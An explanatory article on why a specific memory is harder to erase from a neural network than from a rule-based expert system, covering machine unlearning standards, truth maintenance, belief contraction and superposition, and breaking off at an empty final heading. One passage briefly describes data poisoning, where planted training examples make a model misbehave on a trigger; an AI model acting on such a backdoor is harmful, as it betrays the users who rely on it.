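# Why a specific memory or behaviour is harder to erase from a neural network or a self-modifying AI than from a rule-based system

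## What it means to erase something a system has learned

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen content or behaviour and keep the rest. The field grew out of privacy law. Since 2014, people in the European Union have had a "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask a company to delete the data it holds about them. Companies could do this fairly easily when the data was structured. Google, for example, removed links from its search index. Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that policymakers were not thinking about machine learning at the time. People have since also sought to remove copyrighted text, outdated facts and dangerous knowledge from models.

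How hard it is to erase something a system has learned depends on how the system stores it. An expert system is a program that reasons from facts and rules written by people. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) gives a toy rule of the usual form: IF a person is over 60 AND smokes THEN risk is high. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Programs like these, which store their knowledge as separate, readable facts and rules, are called symbolic systems. Suppose someone asks for their home address, and nothing else, to be erased from a symbolic system. The address is an entry in a file, so an engineer can find and delete it without changing any other entry, including rules that use addresses in general, such as one that matches patients to the nearest clinic. The engineer may also have to delete conclusions the program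 had already drawn from the address, but those are entries in a file too.

The same request could be made of a large language model, which is a neural network, or connectionist system. Its knowledge lies in numerical connection weights, often billions of them, which are set in training by gradient descent. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A loss function measures how little probability the network gave the word that actually came next. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a small step that way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and α is the step size. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

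If the training data included a web page with the address, a few training steps made the street name more probable after the person's name. Other pages changed the same weights before and after those steps. The network also stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions (superposition), so there is no separate line containing the address to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists and legal scholars, starts from the fact that nobody has a method for picking one training example out of a model's weights the way one picks a record out of a database.

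### Four targets

For a network, the request is also ambiguous, because it could refer to several things and a developer can remove one of them while leaving the others. The person might mean the influence of a training record, such as the difference one web page made to the weights, or the fact itself, wherever the network learned it. They might instead object to a skill, such as working out where people live from scattered clues, or to a behavioural tendency, such as giving out home addresses whenever a user asks.

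The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the record is certainly gone. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that the 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete word for word from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 per cent of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with a one-billion-parameter model and 1,000 deleted passages, in which the model again completed a significant share.

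Much of that 40 per cent comes from records that the filter missed. When Liu and colleagues searched the data for a sample of the surviving passages, they found near-duplicates of every one. They also tried a much harsher filter, which removed any text sharing even five consecutive tokens with the passages, about 31 per cent of the data. About one per cent of the passages still survived, mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a network can lose a record's influence and still give the right answer by generalising, though in these models only for rather simple content. An address might survive because a copy with a different abbreviation for "Street" remains in the data, or because the answer follows from what the network learned about other people. Bogen and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which a model trained without someone's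 records produces sensitive information about that person's health, because the user supplies a few public details and the model has learned from the records of similar people.

A model can also stop reproducing its training records while keeping the skill it learned from them. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and who must later unlearn them. The developer could train the model to refuse every question in the stolen set. It would then reproduce none of the solutions, but would still solve other hard problems better than it did before the theft. Data poisoning similarly separates behaviour from recall. An attacker plants training examples to induce later misbehaviour, often set off by a trigger, and that misbehaviour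 is the concern whether or not the model can recite the examples.

It is also hard to decide where a fact ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example about Spiderman. A developer who removes only the copyrighted pictures leaves in photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween, while one who removes everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue destroys a lot that has nothing to do with Spiderman.

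### Three demands on selective erasure

Whatever the target, the person asking wants it removed, the rest left intact, and the target not to come back. It is easy to meet some of these demands and fail another. A company that scraps the whole model removes the address for good, but Bogen and colleagues consider requiring this an extreme reading of the law when the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data.

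*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), divides the demands into five tests and adds a sixth. The first demand needs one test, which measures how much influence the target still has. The second needs two, because a model may keep its general abilities and still change on some unrelated fact. The third also needs two, because the target may return through deliberate attempts to recover it or through ordinary later updates. The sixth test, completeness, is for systems that keep information outside the weights, such as in a search index or a stored memory. Under this scheme, a claim of erasure passes only if residual influence and unwanted change stay below thresholds declared in advance and retained performance stays above its own threshold. These conditions must hold on every path by which the target could reappear, under every kind of access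 tested and at every later time checked, and the claim is unsupported if any check is missing.

The second demand may be the hardest to meet in a network. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that models rebuild memorised passages from features they learned for language in general, rather than storing them in dedicated weights. If that is right, fully removing a passage also damages features the model needs elsewhere. In the paper's stress tests, unlearning methods often left the passage recoverable while also degrading the model.

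### The retraining standard

The classical definition of erasure compares the altered model with one that never saw the data. Let D be the training data and A the training procedure. The forget set F is the part of D to be erased, and the retain set is the rest, D∖F. An unlearning method U takes the trained model A(D) and F and returns a new model, U(A(D), F). The retraining standard requires this new model to be indistinguishable from A(D∖F), the model that the same procedure would have produced without the forget set. However, Yoon and colleagues find that evaluations of language models most often check only whether the model still gives the old answer.

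Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so A(D∖F) is a spread of possible models and not a single one. Exact unlearning requires U(A(D), F) to have the same probability distribution as A(D∖F). Approximate unlearning allows a gap: one fixes a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ, and the distance must not exceed τ. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a model can reveal about any one record. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

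Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero the distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11 per cent likelier under one than under the other. The outcomes may be sets of weights, or they may be answers to a distribution of prompts, which is easier to measure. To estimate such a gap at all, the organisers of a 2023 competition on small image models had entrants produce 512 unlearned models and compared them with 512 retrained ones.

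An expert system can meet this standard with almost no work. If the program has drawn no conclusions from the address, deleting the line that contains it leaves the same knowledge base file that the builders would have had if nobody had typed it.

Retraining a large language model without the forget set, A(D∖F), costs as much as the original training run, and the company loses what it spent on that run. Many thousands of people might request deletion at different times. Yoon and colleagues add that the original pipeline, or the records of where the data came from, may no longer exist. Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to assemble the forget set, which Liu compares to finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. He suggests collecting requests and honouring them together at the next scheduled retraining, perhaps once a year. That is workable for some privacy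 requests but not much use for a newly discovered dangerous skill. Data from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, is much easier to remove because the developer can go back to the model from before that stage.

Retraining falls short of the three demands, in addition to being expensive, which is the usual complaint. The surviving passages found by Liu and colleagues show that the target can remain, and other behaviour can change too. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia text containing real email addresses, each inserted exactly once. They gave it 25,000 prompts, deleted the addresses it produced from the data and repeated the fine-tuning from the base model. The new model produced other people's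 addresses. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. To rule out chance, they also fine-tuned five fresh models on the full data, and these produced fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been close to the threshold for memorisation from the start. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) had already documented this in image classifiers, where removing the most exposed training examples should have improved privacy by a factor of 15 but improved it only by a factor of two after retraining.

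Deleting one person's data can expose another person's, even when the developer follows the procedure correctly. The deletion still succeeds by the retraining standard, because a model trained without the deleted addresses would also have leaked the others.

### Suppression, removal and the quarrel over a word

Since almost nobody retrains, most methods work on the finished model or the software around it. The most important distinction among their results is between suppression, where the content no longer shows in the output but someone can still recover it from the system, and removal, where recovering it is no easier than from a system that never learned it. Chatting with the system will not always reveal the difference, since the address doesn't appear in either case. Telling them apart takes recovery experiments, such as training the model a little further to see whether the address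 appears sooner than it would in a model that never learned it.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking out the influence of chosen training data, and they criticise lawmakers and developers for treating removal and suppression as interchangeable. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of a model, filtering the model's answers does not comply. Retraining the model without that data does not guarantee that the person's address will never appear, because a model that has learned how phone numbers or addresses look can still generate a particular one. Filtering also leaves information in the system, since some part of it must be able to recognise Spiderman in order to block pictures that resemble him. Nor can changing a model control what people do with harmless-looking output. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance,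 and they recommend that policymakers judge it as a best effort.

They nevertheless accept "unlearning" as a term for both goals, as in current usage, but Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for work that has a precisely specified forget set and a comparison with retraining. Much of the work on language models has neither. Yoon and colleagues classify the rest according to whether it lowers the probability of certain outputs, scrambles internal representations, overwrites facts, trains refusals, or filters at run time. On WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, a lower score counts as success, and no retrained model is involved. TOFU, another benchmark, does include a retrained model, but several later papers used TOFU without making the comparison. This omission matters because a lower score is not always better. A model retrained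 without the forget set will often give a partly correct answer from general knowledge, so a model trained to refuse everything resembles it less, despite scoring zero.

Yoon and colleagues answer two obvious objections. The first is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model. They reply that an unaffordable goal is still a distinct goal, and that a paper should name the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the data was added. The second is that a retrained model may still produce the answer from other sources. They reply that in that case it should, since it learned the answer from data it was allowed to use.

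This seems right as a rule about evidence, and it would make many published claims more modest. But it doesn't much help the person with the address, who asked about a fact rather than a subset of D. That fact may be in documents nobody has found. Xu and colleagues note that many such requests have no identifiable training records behind them, and sometimes there are none in the training data at all. Yoon and colleagues would still accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", provided that each qualifier also specifies what counts as proof.

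## How rule-based systems delete facts and rules, and where they fail

An expert system has usually drawn conclusions from an entry by the time someone wants to delete it, so deletion means finding the entry, removing it, and withdrawing whatever depended on it.

The first two steps are easy in a symbolic system, which stores a fact as a relation between named things, such as lives_at(patient_417, "12 Elm Street"). An engineer can search the whole knowledge base for every entry about patient 417, or for the words "Elm Street". Rules usually have names or line numbers, so the engineer can find and delete them in the same way. The search can still miss something, such as "12 Elm St" typed into a free-text note, but a second search will find it.

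The third step needs information that a plain list of facts doesn't contain. Suppose a clinic's program holds two facts about a patient. Fact p is her street address, and fact q is that her family doctor takes only patients from the north of the city. The program has concluded r, that she lives in the north, which follows from either p or q alone. From r it has concluded s, that her reminders should come from the northern clinic. If she asks the clinic to delete her address, r and s should stay, because q still supports them. If she then has q deleted too, both should go. But if the program stored r and s only as two more facts, nobody could tell from the file when to delete them.

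The clinic could delete all its conclusions and derive them again from the remaining facts, which is the symbolic version of retraining. This is practical for a small program but wasteful for one that has spent hours reaching its conclusions. From the late 1970s, researchers looked for ways to avoid it.

### Keeping the reasons

Jon Doyle's solution, in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), was to store each conclusion with the reasons for it. Each time the program draws an inference, it records which items the inference used, and Doyle called this record a justification. In the simplest case, a conclusion is "in", meaning believed, if every item in at least one of its justifications is in, and "out" otherwise. In the clinic's program, r has two justifications, one listing p and one listing q, and s has one, listing r. When the engineer retracts p, r's second justification still holds, so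 r and s stay in. When the engineer also retracts q, r has no valid justification left and goes out, and so does s, because it depends on r.

Checking for a surviving justification can fail when conclusions support each other. Suppose the program also has a rule that anyone who gets reminders from the northern clinic lives in the north. Now s supports r and r supports s. Once p and q are both gone, r and s still justify each other, so both pass the check. Doyle therefore required support to be well-founded, meaning that it traces back to something outside the circle.

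Databases that derive facts by rules have the same problem. One simple method counts the derivations of each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero, but circular support keeps the count above zero. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presented the delete-and-rederive algorithm, which handles circular support by deleting too much at first. When p is deleted, the algorithm deletes every fact with any derivation that used p, including r and s. It then restores whatever still follows from the remaining facts, so r returns because of q, and s returns because of r. When q is deleted too, the algorithm deletes r and s again and cannot restore them. The result is always correct, but the algorithm can do a lot of unnecessary work if many facts have alternative support. In a database of which places in a city are connected by road, closing one street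 deletes every connection with a route along that street, and the algorithm then has to restore most of them because other routes exist.

Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, wanted to compare rival sets of assumptions side by side, as an engineer does when looking for the faulty component in a circuit. Doyle's program could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The system that de Kleer (1986) describes in *An Assumption-based TMS* instead attaches to each conclusion a label, which is a list of the sets of basic assumptions from which the conclusion follows. If p and q are the assumptions, the label of r is

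{{p}, {q}}.

The label of s is the same, because s follows whenever r does. If r had needed both p and q, its label would have been {{p, q}}. To work out an item's label, the system goes through each of the item's justifications, takes one set from the label of every item that the justification uses, and merges them. It does this for every combination of sets, then drops any merged set that contains another and any set recorded as contradictory.

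De Kleer requires every label to be consistent (no listed set leads to a contradiction), sound (the conclusion follows from every listed set) and minimal (no listed set contains another). The label must also be complete, meaning that any consistent set of assumptions from which the conclusion follows contains at least one of the listed sets. The system can then check whether r survives a deletion without any new reasoning. If only q is left, r stands because {q} is still available, but if neither assumption is left, no set in the label is available and r falls.

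Completeness is particularly useful for erasure because it lets an engineer work out in advance which deletions would be enough. In de Kleer's example, a conclusion has the label {{A, B}, {C}, {E}}. To remove the conclusion, the engineer has to break every set in the label by giving up C, E, and either A or B. No comparable list exists for an address that a language model has learned.

The drawback is that labels can become very large, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible sets, which is more than a billion when n is 30. De Kleer presents the method as suited to problems that call for many solutions, and accepts that it takes extra computation when only a few are needed.

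### What truth maintenance leaves behind

These systems were built to save computing time, so an item that loses its support stays in memory, marked as not believed, along with its justifications. If the support returns, the program can restore the item without repeating the work. De Kleer states that an item with an empty label must stay in the database if it has justifications, since a later inference may revive it. In his system, the recommended way to get rid of an unwanted assumption is to declare it contradictory. This adds the assumption to a stored list of combinations to avoid, so a home address deleted this way would still be in memory.

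So retraction in a truth maintenance system is suppression, in the sense used for neural networks. The patient's address no longer affects any answer, but anyone who can open the file can still read it. To remove it, an engineer has to delete the item and every justification or entry in the list of contradictions that mentions it. This is tedious but not difficult, because the justifications show where to look.

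However, the justifications show only what the reasoning program reported. De Kleer's design separates this program, the problem solver, which holds the knowledge of the subject, from a truth maintenance system, which records only which items follow from which. The truth maintenance system treats each item as a bare symbol, and its labels are complete only relative to the inferences it has received. If the problem solver uses the address without reporting it, the label will show no connection. De Kleer writes that difficulties arise when the problem solver bases decisions on current beliefs without reporting that to the truth maintenance system. Paulokat (1992), introducing a collection of workshop talks called *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, contrasts more than a decade of promising theory with the many problems that came up when people tried to connect truth maintenance systems to working programs.

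Deletion can also create beliefs. Doyle allowed a justification to include a second list, of items that must be out for it to hold. This lets a program assume something unless it has evidence to the contrary. Suppose the clinic's program has a default rule that a patient with no address on file lives near her doctor. When the engineer deletes a patient's address, the rule applies as designed, and the program replaces the address with the conclusion that she lives near her doctor, which may well be true.

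### When logic does not settle what to delete

A request to delete a conclusion is harder to carry out, because the engineer has to choose which fact or rule to delete along with it. Suppose the clinic's program stores the facts that the patient lives on Elm Street (p) and that Elm Street is in the north (q), and that only the two together let it derive that she lives in the north (r). She doesn't mind the clinic knowing her street but wants r removed, perhaps because an insurer uses it. If the engineer deletes only r, the program will derive it again from p and q. To prevent this, the engineer must also delete p, q or the rule that connects them.

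Deleting q would make the program's map wrong, and the program could no longer infer the district of anyone else on Elm Street. Deleting p affects only her, but it removes the street name she was happy for the clinic to keep. These facts about patients and maps are good reasons for choosing one deletion over the other, but the two are equally good logically, since r stops following either way. Doyle's program faced the same choice whenever it met a contradiction, and it picked one of the assumptions involved to reject.

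The standard theory of this problem, which researchers now also apply to language models, comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It describes a believer's state as a set K that already contains everything that follows from its members. Contraction, written K ÷ r, means giving up r without putting anything in its place. (This differs from coming to believe that r is false.) The theory has six basic postulates for contraction:

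- *Closure:* the result contains everything that follows from it.
- *Inclusion:* contraction adds nothing to K.
- *Vacuity:* if r was not in K, nothing changes.
- *Success:* r is absent from the result, unless r is a logical truth.
- *Extensionality:* contracting by two logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.
- *Recovery:* contracting by r and then adding r back returns everything that was in K.

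Contraction starts with all the largest subsets of K that do not imply r. In the Elm Street case, some of these keep p and drop q, and others do the reverse. A selection function picks the subsets that seem best, and the contraction keeps only the beliefs they share. If it picks one subset that keeps p and another that keeps q, with the rule kept in both, the contraction contains neither fact, but the believer still holds that at least one of them is true.

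Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when some selection function generates it. The postulates exclude some ways of giving up r, but they allow dropping either p or q. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine which to drop. That depends on the selection function, which someone has to choose. A clinic could rank facts about the map above facts about individual patients, but a different ranking might be right for a mapping company.

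Recovery is the disputed postulate, and a privacy case shows why. Suppose K contains the sentence that the patient lives at 12 Elm Street, Leeds, and therefore also that she lives in Leeds. She asks the clinic to give up the belief that she lives in Leeds. The clinic must also give up the full address, because it implies the city. Months later, the clinic learns from a referral letter that she lives in Leeds and adds this to the file. Recovery requires everything that was in K to return, including the street and house number, even though neither was in the letter.

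This happens because recovery forces the contracted set to keep a conditional. If adding "she lives in Leeds" is to bring back the address, the set must already contain "if she lives in Leeds, she lives at 12 Elm Street". Recovery has some appeal as a principle of minimal change, since a believer should lose no more than necessary. But it fails as a standard for erasure, because it requires the system to keep the secret in a form that can be recovered by adding one harmless fact.

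Systems that store separate entries avoid this. If the knowledge base contains only the address and a general rule that addresses in Leeds are in Leeds, deleting the address leaves only the rule, so adding the city later does not bring the street back. AGM has the problem because its set K does not distinguish what someone entered from what merely follows from it, so the unwanted conditional is already in K before anyone deletes anything. A list of entries does make that distinction, but the result of a deletion then depends on how people wrote the entries. If a nurse typed "lives at 12 Elm Street and is allergic to penicillin" as a single entry, deleting it removes the allergy too. If the nurse had typed two entries, the allergy would have stayed, although the two versions are logically equivalent.

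### Forgetting a symbol

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter proposed a quite different kind of deletion in *Forget It!* (1994). Their operation removes a symbol, such as p, from a theory altogether while keeping every consequence that does not mention it. Let T be the theory, T[p/true] the theory with p replaced everywhere by "true", and T[p/false] the theory with p replaced by "false". Then

forget(T, p) = T[p/true] or T[p/false].

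Removing the symbol p from a theory with two rules, "p implies q" and "r implies p", preserves the connection between r and q. If p is true, the first rule becomes "q" and the second is satisfied automatically, leaving "q". If p is false, the first rule is satisfied automatically and the second becomes "r implies false", leaving "not r". Combining the cases gives "q or not r", which is the same as "r implies q".

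This may be the opposite of what the person asking wanted. The first version of the clinic's program contained p, q, the rules by which each implies r, and the rule that r implies s. Forgetting p leaves q, r and s, since replacing p by "false" contradicts the stored fact p and contributes nothing. Forgetting q then leaves r and s as plain facts. Doyle's system would have withdrawn both, because truth maintenance removes the influence of deleted facts. Lin and Reiter's operation removes every mention of those facts but preserves their influence on everything else, and the result no longer shows where the conclusions came from.

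Forgetting a symbol p preserves the rest of the theory, in that a formula without p follows from the new theory exactly when it followed from the old one. The new theory can get long, because each forgotten symbol may double its length before simplification, but in ordinary propositional logic the operation always works.

In some other rule languages it does not. In answer set programming, rules can include "not", meaning "unless there is reason to believe". To test whether a set of atoms (basic statements) is an answer set of a program, one settles every "not" condition according to that set. The set passes if it satisfies the resulting rules and no smaller set does. A program can have one answer set, several or none.

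In *You Can't Always Forget What You Want* (2016), Ricardo Gonçalves, Matthias Knorr and João Leite proved that no method of forgetting can satisfy a requirement called strong persistence for every program and every choice of atoms to forget. Strong persistence requires that forgetting a set of atoms V from a program P produces a new program that doesn't contain V. If the same rules, also without V, are then added to both programs, the new program must have the same answer sets as P once the atoms in V are removed from P's answer sets. The proof applies to any class of programs that includes the normal ones, whose rules each have a single atom as their conclusion and may use "not" in their conditions.

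A program with four rules shows the problem: u if not v; v if not u; a if u; b if v. It has two answer sets, {u, a} and {v, b}. Suppose someone proposes to forget u and v by replacing it with a program F that mentions only a and b. Call a proper subset of {a, b} a "rival" if it satisfies the rules of F when their "not" conditions are evaluated against {a, b}. If {a, b} satisfies F, it is an answer set of F exactly when it has no rivals.

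| Rules added | Answer sets of the original, without u and v | What this requires of F |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} and {a, b} | {a} is not a rival |
| b | {b} and {a, b} | {b} is not a rival |
| a if b; b if a | {a, b} | the empty set is not a rival |
| none | {a} and {b} | {a, b} has a rival |

The first three requirements exclude every possible rival and the fourth demands one, so F cannot exist.

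Gonçalves and colleagues also found exactly when this happens. They take a set Y of atoms to be kept and consider each way of adding forgotten atoms to it such that the resulting set satisfies the program, but would not if any of the forgotten atoms were dropped while the "not" conditions stayed fixed. For each resulting set, they list all the subsets that satisfy the program under the same fixed "not" conditions, with the forgotten atoms removed. Forgetting with strong persistence is impossible exactly when some Y gives at least one list, but no list that is contained in all the others. In the example, Y is {a, b}. Adding u gives the list {a}, {a, b}, adding v gives the list {b}, {a, b}, and neither list contains the other.

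An engineer could easily delete all four lines containing u and v, but then a and b would never be derived. The theorem rules out deleting the atoms while preserving every relation among the remaining ones under every possible addition to the program. A clinic that will never add certain rules, or that can accept a slightly different relation between a and b, may still find a program that works. Even so, the four rules are easy to read, yet they contain a dependence between a and b that no program without u and v can reproduce.

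### Thousands of interacting rules

The examples so far have had a handful of rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers it sold, and by 1987 XCON had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of the rules changed every year, or about twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. The company was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

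Every one of the 6,200 rules was readable, but large systems of this kind are hard to change because their rules affect one another through shared data. When a rule's conditions hold, it can run and change the data, which may allow other rules to run or prevent them from running. If several rules could run, the system chooses among them by a fixed preference, often for the rule with the more specific conditions. For example, one rule might put any unplaced component in the next free slot, while another leaves a gap if the component is a disk controller and the next slot is beside the power supply. An engineer who deletes the second rule also changes what the first one does, since it will now put disk controllers beside the power supply. Nothing in the text of the first rule shows this. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, and although most pairs do not interact, someone has to know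 which ones do. No one person could maintain all the knowledge about Digital's products, so the developers divided the rules into modules to let each maintainer specialise.

XCON's figures are limited evidence about deletion because they cover changes of every kind, including new rules for new products, and Soloway and colleagues do not report how often removing a rule broke something. The staff did make large-scale changes year after year, and the system kept working. Readable rules made this possible, but it still took a lot of work.

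Maintaining a legal expert system is closer to a pure deletion problem, because when a legislature repeals a provision, the rules based on it must be deleted. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, observe that amendments and repeals come at irregular and unpredictable times, and that the difficulty of keeping up has limited the practical use of such systems. The difficulty of a repeal depends a lot on how the programmers divided the law into rules. A maintainer can find and delete a rule that corresponds to one provision, but if a programmer combined three provisions into one rule for efficiency, repealing one of them means rewriting the rule, which requires understanding the other two.

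In all these systems, searching the file can confirm that an entry or rule is gone and that the rest of the text is unchanged. A deleted rule also cannot come back through ordinary use, unless the system writes its own rules. Working out which conclusions should be deleted with it requires a complete record of the reasoning, and finding out how the remaining rules will now behave requires running them. Neither the record nor the run helps the clinic decide between the patient's street and the map.

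## Why a memory in a neural network has no address of its own

XCON's rules affected one another when the program ran, but each rule still had its own lines in the file. A neural network stores different memories in the same numbers, called weights. A network with only two weights is enough to show how this affects deletion.

### A memory with two weights

Suppose a clinic uses a tiny network to record which patients live in the north of the city, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each patient has a key, a pair of numbers describing them, and the network has two weights, W = (w₁, w₂). The network answers by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the patient's key and adding the results. Ada's key is k₁ = (1, 0) and Ben's is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both live in the north, so the network must return 1 for both. Ada's key gives w₁ = 1 and Ben's gives 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 0.5 and W = (1,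 0.5).

More than half of Ben's answer comes from w₁, which Ada's answer also depends on. The overlap between their keys, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, is 0.6. This overlap may reflect something they have in common, such as the same family doctor.

Now Ben asks the clinic to erase him, and an engineer decides that his key should return 0. The smallest change to the weights that does this is to subtract Ben's key, which gives W = (0.4, −0.3). Ben's key now returns 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, but Ada's answer has fallen from 1 to 0.4, a drop equal to her overlap with Ben, 0.6. Every other patient's answer also falls by that patient's overlap with Ben, so someone whose key is at right angles to his would lose nothing. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a similar result for gradient-based unlearning, where updates that forget some data damage performance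 on the rest when the two sets are closely aligned, and can leave it unharmed when they are not.

The engineer could try again, this time preserving Ada's answer. Keeping w₁ at 1 means that w₂ must drop to −0.75 for Ben's key to return 0. Ada's answer is now right, but the change also affects Cara, whose key is (0, 1) and whom nobody had listed for protection. The clinic never trained the network on her, and it used to return 0.5 for her, a reasonable output for an undecided case. It now returns −0.75, which is further off than the −0.3 it would have returned if the engineer had not protected Ada's answer.

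Removing one memory while protecting another requires more distortion as their overlap grows. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that if two directions have length 1 and overlap ρ, a linear edit that removes one and leaves the other exactly as it was must stretch some input by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). For Ada and Ben this minimum is 1.25, and the edit that protects Ada stretches an input by exactly that factor. With an overlap of 0.99 the minimum would be about 7. If the two directions lie on the same line, no such edit exists. Samanta and colleagues also trained 30 small networks in which two features pointed in opposite directions, and removing one feature's direction more than doubled the error on the other.

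The retraining standard gives yet another answer. If the clinic had trained the network on Ada alone, starting with all weights at zero, gradient descent would have moved the weights only in the direction of her key and ended at W = (1, 0). These are also the smallest weights that give the right answer for her. With these weights, Ben's key returns 0.6 because the network generalises from Ada to someone who resembles her.

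| Network | Weights | Ada | Ben | Cara | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest edit | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| Edit protecting Ada | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Retrained without Ben | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Removing Ben's influence and removing the answer about Ben therefore require different weights. Both edits also left the network further from the retrained one than it was before editing. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows that this can happen in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Methods that raise the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set can converge to a model that is further from the retrained one than the original was, because the two sets are statistically dependent.

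### Why networks let memories overlap

The clinic could have avoided this problem by giving every patient a key at right angles to all the others, but two weights allow only two such keys. With keys like these, the network also couldn't apply what it learned from existing patients to new ones.

Connectionist researchers in the 1980s valued overlap for this reason. In their chapter *Distributed Representations* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described a scheme in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. What a network learns about one thing then carries over to things with similar patterns, as it did from Ada to Ben.

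Overlap also lets a network store more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers that a layer passes on). Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues used the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions.

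*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example that shows why it is worthwhile for features to share storage. Suppose a network has to store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, and each feature is independently present with probability p. The network can store the first minus the second, so that a positive number means the first feature is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both. The expected number of mistakes is therefore 2p². If the network used the number for only one feature and ignored the other, the expected number would be p. Sharing makes fewer mistakes whenever p is below a half, and a tenth as many when p is 5 per cent.

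A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, so, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. However, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger networks have far more room for features that overlap slightly. Shi and colleagues show that if d vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

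With 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between any two is at least 0.015. Deleting one feature's direction would remove very little of any other single feature, but the other 49,999 together would lose, on average, at least 11.5 times as much squared length as the target.

In practice the damage is probably spread less evenly than that. Shi and colleagues describe toy models that arrange correlated features in clusters. If language models do the same, deleting one feature would mostly harm the features correlated with it. Deleting one address, for example, could also erase other facts about the same street. The amount of damage in a real model has to be measured.

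Superposition may also help explain why larger models perform better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions at most. In their toy model, when all features were in superposition, the loss halved each time the number of dimensions doubled. Four families of open language models came close to this pattern. Among toy models with the same number of dimensions, those with more superposition had a lower loss. A network that gave every memory its own place would therefore have to be much larger to perform as well.

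Most of the detailed evidence comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Nobody has a list of the true features in a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate them. Shi and colleagues mention a forecasting network whose performance barely changed when its representation had room for more features, so the researcher concluded that it didn't need superposition. But erasing one memory can damage another even when a network has no more features than dimensions. Ada and Ben were two patients in two dimensions, and deleting Ben's entry still damaged Ada's because their keys overlapped.

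### The order of training

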